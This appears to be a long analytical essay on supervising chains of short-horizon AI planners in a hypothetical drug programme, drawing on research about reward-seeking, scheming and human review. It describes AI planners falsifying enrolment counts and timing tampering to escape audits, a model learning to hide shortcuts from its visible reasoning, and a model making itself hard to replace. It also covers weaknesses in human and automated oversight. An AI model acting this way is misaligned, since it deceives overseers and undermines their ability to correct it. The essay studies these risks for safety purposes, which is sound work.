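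Withholding the final goal can make a planner stop too early. Anthropic's agents stopped early because they could see what earlier agents had finished but had no clear account of what remained. Describing the finished product in detail fixed this. A planner given information only about quarters 1 to 11 might treat a successful dosing study as the end of the project. The reviewer would then have to supply the missing direction every quarter, which would take much more than 2 bits.

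Separating the material by who wrote it seems more promising. The company can keep its goal, rules and current permissions in a file that every planner reads and only the reviewer can change. The planners' notes then contain results, failures and suggestions, and no planner should treat a suggestion as a rule. Agents don't always work this way today. In Mishra-Sharma's project, Claude could edit the file of instructions that guided its later work, and Mishra-Sharma sometimes followed its progress by phone.

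Several results support the separation. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes keeping users' conditions apart from the summary of the task. Arike and colleagues found significantly less drift when the instructions stated the goal more forcefully and told the agent to ignore the competing one. In Chu's tasks, the instructions included a vague sentence saying that some actions need approval, and a small share of summaries then demanded approval for ordinary actions. Replacing that sentence with one that explained where requirements come from cut invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks, and hardly changed how often agents asked for approvals they did need.

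An authoritative file won't remove every stray direction. When Chu planted a false approval in a summary and added the true permissions below it, the correction only partly overrode the false approval. The file also doesn't change the other channels. Even with a rule against favouring suppliers, if a half-built tablet line fits only one supplier's machines, the quarter 12 planner would have good reasons, all short-term, to keep buying from that supplier.

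## How training can give short-step planners longer aims

The quarter 12 planner kept its supplier for reasons that concerned only that quarter. Another planner might keep the same supplier to improve the programme's position in year five. A company can't prevent this just by assigning three-month tasks, because training can push a planner to look further ahead than its tasks last, depending on details that even the people doing the training can miss.

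### Two meanings of "episode"

Researchers divide an agent's training into episodes, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. In *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is any natural-looking unit that developers call an episode, usually because they give the reward at its end. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training punishes a model for ignoring its consequences.

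For the quarterly planner, the intuitive episode is the quarter. The incentivized episode depends on which events can influence training. Carlsmith points out that if training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because nothing that happens after July can affect an update. That limit barely constrains training on simulated drug programmes, which can run through eight years in an afternoon.

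The same three-month task can therefore come with very different incentives.

| How the company trains its planner | Intuitive episode | How far ahead real consequences can affect training |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer scores each plan before anyone carries it out | One quarter | No further than the review |
| The company scores each plan by the results at the end of the quarter | One quarter | One quarter |
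| An audit in quarter 8 changes the score of the quarter 5 plan | One quarter | Up to a year |
| Every year, the company copies the planners with the best recent results and drops the worst | One quarter | Up to a year |

Developers train language models to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, but this training can also push the models to look further ahead. The computation a model does at one token can help it predict later tokens, and training encourages it to do such work early. Treating each prediction as a separate episode is therefore misleading, even though it is the intuitive choice.

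### Short rewards and long thoughts

Even if the incentivized episode is one quarter, the planner may still reason about later quarters. Christiano observed that language models learn a reasonable understanding of how the world develops over long periods just from predicting the next word. He expected that understanding to keep improving even if their training horizon stayed the same. When a reviewer scores a planner's tablet work by its use in year six, training encourages the planner even more directly to learn about that year.

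Carlsmith argues that short-range training can produce long-range goals, although a planner can also understand year six without having any goals for it. Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of getting as many coins as possible in those ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward, in which case training doesn't favor the shorter one. Which goal the model learns then depends on other factors, such as which is simpler for the network to represent. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has never selected anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, although some people do care about those effects.

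The theorem in the MONA paper does not exclude this, because an aim can survive training without earning anything extra.

However, training can also penalize longer aims. A model that aims to collect as many coins as possible over all time will sometimes give up coins now to get more next week, and training will penalize it for that. A developer could create many such choices by giving planners chances to sacrifice some of this quarter's score for a higher score next quarter, while scoring them only on this quarter. That should weaken the longer aim, unless the planner detects that it is in training and acts short-sighted to preserve that aim.

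Developers may also want the longer aim. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a company immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to increase long-term profits. If the people giving the rewards have good enough judgment, the model may earn the most by pursuing long-term profit itself. A reviewer's approval in a chain works the same way. Ngo's conversion of approval into reward concerned only which actions training favours, but Carlsmith's example suggests that training might also favour a planner that cares about year eight. This becomes more plausible as the reviewer's foresight improves.

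### How punishing old tricks could lengthen a planner's aims

In 2022, Christiano described how a company could accidentally lengthen its systems' aims. He was commenting on Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, which argues that AI will not gain power through elaborate long-range strategy. His mechanism starts with a system that has only short tasks and needs only ordinary skill at long-term planning.

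Longer aims can begin with how a company judges an AI's work. Christiano gave the example of an AI that writes code. With process-based feedback, people read the code, ask the AI to explain its decisions and evaluate everything on paper. With outcome-based feedback, they run the code, monitor the computing resources it uses and look at what users say in the first hour. Christiano thought that using only process-based feedback would put a company at a disadvantage, though he wasn't sure how large. Running an engineer's code is a very useful test, especially as the engineer gets better and the manager finds the decisions harder to judge.

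A drug company would face the same temptation. The regulator's decision comes only once in eight years, which is too rare to teach a planner much about its early steps, but the company can count how many volunteers enrolled by the end of the quarter. Suppose it starts scoring plans by that number.

This gives the planner a reason to improve the number by any means. In Christiano's example, the AI might write software that hides evidence of trouble, alters logs or destroys complaints from users. The planner might arrange for clinics to count volunteers who should have failed the medical screening. It doesn't need a long-term goal to do this, because the false count improves the number within the quarter.

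In quarter 8, an auditor compares the enrolment records with the clinics' own files and finds out what happened in quarter 5. The company marks the quarter 5 plan as an example of what not to do and trains its planners on it. They stop producing plans like that one, which could mean either of two things:

- They have learned not to tamper with the count.
- They have learned not to tamper in any way that the company would find out about later.

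Both kinds of planner would pass every audit so far. But a planner of the second kind has to plan for audits several quarters away, although the company only wanted a good quarter's work. If the next scandal takes two years to come to light and the company trains on that too, the planners have reason to look two years ahead. Christiano expected that if a company kept doing this, the only failures left would eventually be the ones it could not correct. He compared the problem to overfitting, in which a model learns the particular examples it trained on instead of the pattern behind them.

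The argument depends on which of the two lessons a planner learns. Honesty is the simpler one, since an honest planner doesn't have to predict what auditors will check. But the company still rewards high enrolment, so a planner that inflates the count without getting caught will score higher than an honest one. More frequent and less predictable audits make honesty easier to learn by comparison.

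### Five per cent of the planners

Christiano added that the same thing could happen even if nobody trained on the bad examples. Suppose 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. If the short-term systems keep tampering when they get the chance and people keep removing the ones they catch, the long-term systems will come to dominate.

For example, the company might start with 1,000 planners, 950 with short-term goals and 50 with long-term goals. In each round, audits catch 40% of the remaining short-term planners, and the company discards them. The long-term planners behave well for the time being, so the audits never catch them.

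| Rounds of audits | Short-term planners left | Long-term planners left | Long-term share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 1 | 570 | 50 | 8% |
| 3 | 205 | 50 | 20% |
| 6 | 44 | 50 | 53% |
| 10 | 6 | 50 | 90% |

No planner has changed its goals, and the company's records look better every round.

The result depends heavily on how many planners are honest at the start. If 100 of the 950 short-term planners never tamper, after ten rounds there are 100 honest planners, 50 long-term ones and about five tamperers that the audits have missed. The long-term share is then about a third, and further audits will hardly change it, because they can't distinguish honest planners from long-term ones that are waiting to tamper. The illustration also assumes that long-term planners already exist. Carlsmith's gold-coin example suggests how they could arise.

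Developers could replace these invented rates with measured ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to calculate which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If a developer could measure how often a model plans around future audits, the method could help show whether punishing old tricks makes such planning more common.

### Selection in a very small game

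Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had already shown, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, that selection can make short-sighted learners act for the future. They built a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move, so its reward in each round depends on both that move and its current one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
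| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting now earns it half a point more than cooperating but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −½ per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained agents only on the reward for the current round, so a properly short-sighted agent should defect. Cooperation is a warning sign here because it means the agent is giving up reward now to gain more in a later round, even though cooperation is usually the good outcome in this game.

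Under ordinary training, the agents almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. The rewards stayed the same, but agents in large populations often learned to cooperate.

A short calculation shows why. If an agent cooperates with probability p in every round, its average reward is

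p − p/2 − ½ = (p − 1)/2

which rises as p rises. Ordinary training compares two actions in the same round, and defecting always wins. The outer loop compares whole agents, and the agents that cooperate more have higher scores because their own earlier cooperation put them in a better position.

This happened even when the outer loop made replacements after every round, so the effect didn't depend on adding up rewards over time. It only required that agents cooperating now had probably cooperated in the last round too. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of what each action earns, without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly sees cooperation followed by cooperation, which earns 0, and defection followed by defection, which earns −½. It can then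 estimate that defection is no better than cooperation, although defection earns more in any given round.

Each agent in the population experiments consisted of a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting, so it can't have had any view about the next round. The result is therefore evidence that selection can produce far-sighted behaviour, but not that it produces far-sighted goals. Carlsmith also expects outer loops to have much less influence than the direct updates of ordinary training in many cases.

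A company running chains, though, can easily create an outer loop without noticing. Suppose it runs 20 drug programmes with separately trained planners, and each year it drops the four planners with the worst recent results and puts copies of the four best in their place. The planners that get copied will tend to be those that spent part of earlier quarters preparing for later ones. That preparation will include useful work, but it may also include winning over department heads.

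Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping. The agents rotate among copies of the game, so one agent's cooperation benefits whichever agent comes next. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although it could still reach 20% in small populations with very frequent replacement. The company could likewise move its planners to a different programme every quarter and include each programme's history in the handoff. But if all the planners are copies of one model, rotation won't help when the company later compares that model with another, because the model still benefits from its own preparations.

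The remedy also failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service whose recommendations changed what its readers liked. With population-based training, the recommender learned more quickly to predict clicks, but it also changed readers' interests faster and to a greater extent. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, those trained this way changed readers' interests more than ordinarily trained ones only if they were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones changed readers' interests less than their ordinarily trained counterparts, so a test on weak planners might miss the problem.

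### Whom a trained model tries to please

Later experiments have tested language models for a related tendency to put whatever produces the reward ahead of the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of a model that had received different amounts of reinforcement learning. They used invented documents to teach each version the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as its users or the law, then tracked whose preferences it followed.

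*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The tendency may depend on the model or on how its developers trained it. The test also measures only whom a model tries to please, not how far ahead it would plan to please them.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* contrasts a model that wants a high reward in the current episode with one that wants people to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. In a chain, a planner that wants only a high score for quarter 5 has no reason to care about quarter 6, but one that wants the company to keep using it has a reason to become hard to replace, for instance by writing files that other models find difficult to follow.

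### Would companies fall into the trap?

Barak and Edelman objected that Christiano's mechanism requires companies to ignore the danger he described. Company leaders might not believe the warnings, or might believe them but keep using outcome-based feedback because their competitors do. In either case, the tampering would have to be so well hidden that leaders didn't expect it to hurt their profits. Barak and Edelman thought this would be difficult even for a superhuman system, and they expected some of the damage to show and alarm people.

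Another participant compared the situation to climate change, where decades of evidence have produced only slow action. Barak and Edelman's side answered that carbon emissions mostly harm people other than the emitter. They argued that a dishonest AI would harm the company using it, much as a dishonest employee would, and companies already spend money on preventing fraud.

The drug programme has examples of both. A false enrolment count harms the company, which will run a trial on the wrong volunteers and may lose years of work. A hidden side effect that appears ten years after approval mostly harms patients, and the managers responsible may have left by then.

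Christiano agreed that tampering would affect profits, and that AI systems wouldn't be especially good at hiding it until training made them so. But he argued that a company can stop a problem from hurting profits without solving it. If a fault is common enough to affect profits, developers can usually train it out of a capable model quickly, and the enrolment figures will then look fine whichever lesson the model has learned. He expected companies to adopt a real technical solution if an easy one existed. Otherwise, he expected strong pressure to take the quick route, with each company reasoning that if it held back, another would go ahead.

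Barak also questioned whether training would continue once a system was in use. He imagined an AI programmer as a consultant with thousands of years of experience who arrives for one project and has no stake in how the company later rates the code. Christiano replied that a system trained on outcomes would keep choosing actions that would have scored well in training, including tampering. If it behaved very differently in use, it would probably do worse work, and the company would have reason to resume training it.

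Barak's suggestion would still help a chain. If the company freezes its planner before quarter 1, an auditor's findings in quarter 8 can't change that planner's aims. But the next version could still learn longer aims, because a developer with eight quarters of audited records will be tempted to train on them.

Finally, Barak proposed dividing the work among AI systems with separate, measurable goals. One would write code to make a website faster, another would earn credit for finding bugs, and people could understand each measure even if they couldn't follow the code. Christiano agreed that companies would build systems like this and was fairly optimistic about it. But he compared it to people with no knowledge of software overseeing senior engineers who are building Amazon and care only about looking good that day. The engineers could argue with each other and propose tests of each other's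 work, but he doubted that a layperson could settle their disputes. He thought people get good results from experts mainly by building trust over a long time.

Neither side was certain of the outcome. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time. He could accept a 75% chance that everything would be fine, but thought 99% would be hard to defend. He also thought experiments could show whether training makes models refrain from tampering or only teaches them to pass the tests.

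### What Google's accidental penalty taught a model

In October 2026, Google published an example of training that changed what people could see more than it changed what the model did. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it writes while working out an answer, which people can read to check for cheating. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes its main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

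During the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, going by the 26% increase, 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts then rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80. These estimates are rough because the 26% refers to signs of cheating, not confirmed cases, but they suggest that most of the 61% drop came from the model writing less about each shortcut. Someone reading the reasoning at the end of the run could still have found nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, even though a count of suspicious words would have suggested that cheating had fallen by more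 than half.

In a similar Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the model's silence about cheating in the other run. The effect's size may differ in other models, since Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what their reasoning shows. But OpenAI had also found that models learn to hide their intentions when training puts pressure on their reasoning, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025).

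In a chain, the reviewer mostly sees plans and notes. If the company trains planners to avoid sentences that worry the reviewer, while still rewarding them for good quarterly results, it risks repeating Google's accident. As with late results, the reviewer can safely act on a worrying sentence as long as the company doesn't train on it. That takes discipline, because a developer would like to train on rejected plans.

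The run supports one part of Christiano's argument, that penalising visible misbehaviour can make it harder to see. It is not evidence that the model acquired longer aims. The penalty applied to reasoning about the task at hand, so the model only had to learn to leave certain things out. It did not need to think about who might examine its work months later.

A test of the longer aim would need a delay between each plan and its audit. Developers could train planners in simulated programmes where audits always happen three quarters after each plan, and punish any tampering the audits find. They could then tell the planners that audits will now happen after six quarters, and give them chances to tamper in ways that would come to light after four or five quarters. An honest planner would behave as before, but one that had learned to avoid getting caught would start turning down chances to tamper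 in ways that come to light in the fifth quarter. It used to take those chances because the old audits happened too early to find the tampering.

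## What a human reviewer can and cannot judge at a checkpoint

If training has given a planner longer-term aims than its developers intended, the human reviewer may be the last safeguard. The reviewer also has to catch ordinary mistakes and make sure the programme is still heading toward an outcome the company wants. These jobs need different evidence, and people are much better at some of them than at others.

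### Workmanship, usefulness and direction

Suppose the quarter 9 planner proposes a dosing study that leaves out people with kidney disease. The reviewer can ask three questions about it.

| | The reviewer's question | What they need to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Workmanship | Is this a well-designed study? | The plan, and perhaps a statistician's opinion of it |
| Usefulness | Will it help get the drug to patients? | The plan and a forecast of the later quarters |
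| Direction | Are the plans together leading somewhere the company doesn't want? | Every plan so far, and the original aims |

Workmanship is the easiest to judge because most of the evidence is in the plan. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error. The reviewer might approve a sensible dose without seeing the line of code that converts volunteers' weights from pounds to kilograms. To judge usefulness, the reviewer has to make the kind of value estimate that approval in a chain depends on. A reviewer who reads only the quarter 9 plan can't judge direction at all, because leaving out people with kidney disease is a normal precaution in an early trial.

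### How 32 acceptable plans add up

Suppose every quarter's plan narrows the group of patients the drug is meant for by 3%. One plan excludes people with kidney disease, the next excludes people on blood thinners, and a later one excludes people over 80. Each exclusion makes the results easier to interpret. After 32 quarters the share of patients left is

0.97³² ≈ 0.38

The company set out to treat everyone with the disease and now has evidence for only 38% of them. Nobody would have approved that in quarter 1, but it happened without anyone approving the total loss because each reviewer saw a loss of 3%.

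The programme can lose its options in the same way. In quarter 3 the company drops its back-up compound to save money, which seems safe while it has two suppliers and its own toxicology laboratory. In quarter 7 it drops the second supplier, and in quarter 12 it closes the laboratory. By quarter 20, a reviewer who dislikes the latest plan has nothing to replace it with. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to step in and some way to change what happens. This reviewer can still veto the plan under the company's rules, but no longer has a way to change what happens.

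Money already spent can also make a bad programme worth continuing. Suppose the company expected in quarter 1 to spend $200 million on a drug worth $300 million. By the end of quarter 16 it has spent $120 million, the remaining work will cost another $100 million, and the drug now looks worth only $130 million. The reviewer is right to approve the next plan, because the drug is worth more than the remaining work will cost, but the whole programme will have cost $220 million for a return of $130 million. This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which a reviewer continues *because* of the money already spent and might approve the plan even if the drug were worth only $80 million.

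A planner whose goal was to keep the programme running could exploit this by spending heavily in the early quarters. That would lower the remaining cost at every later checkpoint and make each approval easier to justify.

Reliance on earlier work has a similar effect. In quarter 7, the company could cheaply correct an early error about how the body absorbs the compound by running a small study. By quarter 18, the same study might show that the company has to redo the dose, the tablet and the large trial, so the people who would order the study have a reason not to.

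All of this can happen by accident, but *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that someone could also deliberately lead an agent to an approval point through harmless-looking steps that together break a rule.

### What 32 reviews are worth

The programme has 32 reviews, including the approval of the first plan. Suppose it is heading for a bad outcome from the start, and reviewers have a 10% chance of noticing at each review. If the chances are independent, the probability that reviewers miss the problem every time is 0.9³², or about 3%, so the company has about a 97% chance of finding out.

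Now suppose that all the reviewers share the same blind spot, so either all of them can see the problem or none can. If the chance that they can see it is 10%, the chance of catching it stays at 10% even after the other 31 reviews.

Most real cases will lie between these two. For example, reviewers might notice half of all bad directions 20% of the time and never notice the other half. The average is still 10% per review, but 32 reviews now catch only about 50% of bad directions. A company that measured only the average couldn't tell this case from the independent one. It would have to check whether every reviewer misses the same problems.

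Reviewers' blind spots seem likely to recur from one checkpoint to the next, because the same person may review many quarters in a row, and a replacement will probably have similar training and read the same planner-written files.

Even the 97% chance of noticing a problem at some point may not be enough, because noticing late may not help. The chance that a reviewer notices in one of the first four reviews is only 34%, and the company signs its five-year supply contract in quarter 4. False alarms also accumulate. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of objecting to a good programme's direction at each review, about 81% of good programmes will face at least one such objection, and managers may learn to ignore objections.

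### Checking a plan and making one

A reviewer can recognize a good plan without being able to write one. Carlsmith uses this point to argue that a long-range task beyond human ability doesn't always need a superhuman AI with dangerous long-term goals. In his example, a person wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. They ask an AI that can make a plan and adapt it as events unfold. The AI cares only about the immediate reward for each suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward.

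If the person can recognize good next steps, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to suggest steps that lead to a billion dollars by legal and ethical means. The person then achieves something they couldn't have planned alone, and the AI never needs to have making money as a goal. Carlsmith adds that such an AI may be better described as a succession of agents with very short horizons than as one persistent agent. Such a succession closely resembles a chain of short-horizon planners.

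He takes several doubts seriously. Some tasks may be too hard for people even to check. Developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to keep them short-term, or someone may easily turn the finished system into a long-range planner. Training an AI directly on the long-term goal may also work better. On checking, he notes that an AI that can persuade people to reward bad plans will produce plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for taking over. This distinction matters a great deal for takeover risk, but a bad plan can still harm people, for example by leading a volunteer to take the wrong dose.

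The argument works best when a reviewer can see a plan's merits before anyone carries it out. A statistician can tell from the plan whether a trial has enough volunteers, even if someone else had to design it. But suppose the drug seriously damages the liver of one patient in 5,000. Nothing in the quarter 3 plan would reveal this, and a trial with 3,000 patients would have about a 55% chance of including no case. To check a plan like that, the reviewer would have to forecast its results, which may be no easier than planning.

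In Carlsmith's example, a lawyer can read a business plan and say whether it is legal, but it is much harder to tell from the plan whether it will make a billion dollars. Experienced investors often get such questions wrong. A reviewer may therefore be quite good at keeping a chain within the rules but poor at judging whether it will succeed.

### Asking before important decisions

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed that developers build AI systems that ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone, instead of on set dates. He expected AI to outperform people at nearly every job, which would create strong pressure to let it run companies and perhaps armies and governments.

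To approve an action, the human would have to understand the reasons for it and its costs and benefits, not just click "OK". The AI might have to teach them the background first, and even quiz them to check that they had understood.

Schulman called the idea deeply flawed, partly because it slows everything down and so would face constant pressure to be dropped. He thought the most serious flaw was that regulators would be pressured to stop AI from doing things it should be allowed to do. He compared this to the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. Such restrictions could prevent many of the benefits of AI.

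In the drug programme, his rule would catch the supply contract on the day the planner proposed it, but not the shrinking group of patients, because no single 3% exclusion is important enough to need approval. An approval rule based on the size of each decision misses changes that build up over many small decisions, as does a reviewer who reads one plan at a time.

Parts of the proposal are now common. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists previewing the plan and confirming irreversible steps among the most practical forms of oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. The requirement that people understand what they approve has been harder to meet.

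### How often people say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

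That difference is encouraging for chained planning, where the reviewer reads a plan every quarter instead of approving each order for test tubes. But it is weak evidence, because most commands are routine and deserve approval, while a plan gives people much more to disagree with. Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they found faults.

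People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. It notes that approving every action was the default, so part of the change may just be people adjusting their settings.

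Humans had some involvement in 87% of the actions that agents built by other companies on Anthropic's models took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. If drug companies follow the same pattern, the hardest parts of a programme will get the least human attention per action.

To find out how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people reviewing their own work might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish these results, since it was replacing approval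 requests with an automated check.

### Faults that look fine

Careful reviewers also miss things. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 36 people completed short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew these tests covered only basic functions. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the total should have been zero.

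Participants faced 71 hidden faults and fixed 28. They rarely failed out of laziness, since in 65 cases they did some checking beyond the supplied tests. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the fault, and in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't see what it meant. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 faults they didn't fix.

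A company therefore can't rely on a reviewer's confidence, or on a record showing that they ran some checks. Time spent was a better indicator, with participants averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the faults, while advanced programmers fixed 57%.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated suggestions despite contrary evidence, and one cause is the effort of correcting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants could correct an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra work and when they viewed AI more favourably.

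A record of success is another likely cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were correct and about 20% when they were wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A reviewer who has seen ten good quarters in a row is in a similar position. An organization that follows the Singapore Consensus and relaxes approvals after a run of good results is too, unless it keeps testing whether its reviewers can still spot a bad result.

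Other evidence suggests that experts doing their own jobs are less vulnerable to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, researchers could not reliably tell which clinical notes came from doctors who had a chatbot's help, so those doctors were probably not copying its assessments. The trial provides less evidence about what happens when the chatbot is wrong, which matters most for a checkpoint.

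A drug company's reviewer should be an expert with a lot at stake, so the testers' 13.6% is probably too pessimistic for them. But nearly all these experiments tested workmanship on a single item where the right answer was already known, and none of them required anyone to notice that 20 good answers in a row were leading to a bad outcome.

### Fresh reviewers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI gradually makes people worse at it, because the more work the AI does, the less they practice the skills they need to check that work. They recommend rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognize fatigue and having them keep up their own professional skills.

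The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports giving people breaks, but it happened within one session. The problem for someone who reviews a plan every three months is getting used to success. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of how quickly this can happen. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may exaggerate the effect.

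The same study gives a reason to keep the same reviewers. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out. They fixed 28% of the hidden faults before that and 51% afterwards. Their checks became better targeted, though not more frequent. Practice may explain part of the improvement. A new reviewer would lack that experience, along with anything the old one remembers that isn't in the files, such as the volunteers who complained of nausea.

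The company could keep its regular reviewer and occasionally bring in someone who approved none of the earlier plans and so has no past decision to defend. It could also put deliberate faults into a few plans each year, see who finds them, and, before anyone acts on those plans, show reviewers what they missed. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, recommends this general approach, treating human review as a control that a company must test because automation bias, workload, missing information and badly placed approval points can all weaken it.

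### Reviewing the whole trajectory

Someone has to look at many steps together to judge where a plan is heading. *The Troy Moment* (2026), which tested AI agents on impossible tasks, recommends examining an agent's whole sequence of decisions because serious harm may come from actions that each look plausible.

A reviewer who has the whole record can still miss important errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent that displays every step it takes. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. People found the record long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result.

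The researchers then tried shorter displays with another 12 people. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary of the task's requirements and how the agent had met them. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. This is a problem for process-based feedback, which relies on people telling good work from work that merely looks orderly. In a final study, a new display based on requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster but didn't make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. People who missed an error with the new display were also more confident than those who missed one with the old display.

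The tasks were short and had definite answers, so the results don't show how well people would spot a bad direction in an eight-year programme. They do suggest that the reviewer should compare the programme with its original requirements instead of reading its history from beginning to end.

Some requirements can be tracked as running totals. In quarter 1 the company could decide that the drug must remain suitable for at least 80% of its intended patients. With a 3% exclusion every quarter, the programme would cross that line in quarter 8, and a spreadsheet could show this. Such a limit works only for dangers that somebody foresaw at the start. For other dangers, *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) suggests that whatever an agent hands back should state what would reverse the decision. The plan to drop the back-up compound, for example, might list two raised liver readings as grounds for reversal.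 A reviewer in quarter 10 could then look for those readings without reconstructing the argument.

The reviewer could also ask whether the company would have started the programme if it had known in quarter 1 what it knows now. In the sunk-cost example, it would not have, although finishing is still the better choice. The question is useful anyway, because the answer gives the company a reason to look for what went wrong in its approvals before it starts another programme.

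### AI help for the reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check built on a language model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that it let through.

The human testers also added little to the AI check. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed. If their errors had been independent of the check's, they should have caught about 16, or 13.6%. Using both would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People and the AI tended to miss the same commands, so a company can't multiply their error rates together to estimate how many commands both would miss.

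In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the cases it missed, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The check looks for commands that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems, so it isn't designed to catch a slowly shrinking group of patients.

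Anthropic's AI reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results it got back. When Anthropic included those, the reviewer did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped. The company thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to influence the judgement. This design would be easy to copy in a chain. A drug company could have an AI compare each quarter's contracts, spending and trial rules with the original aims, without showing it the planner's reasons.

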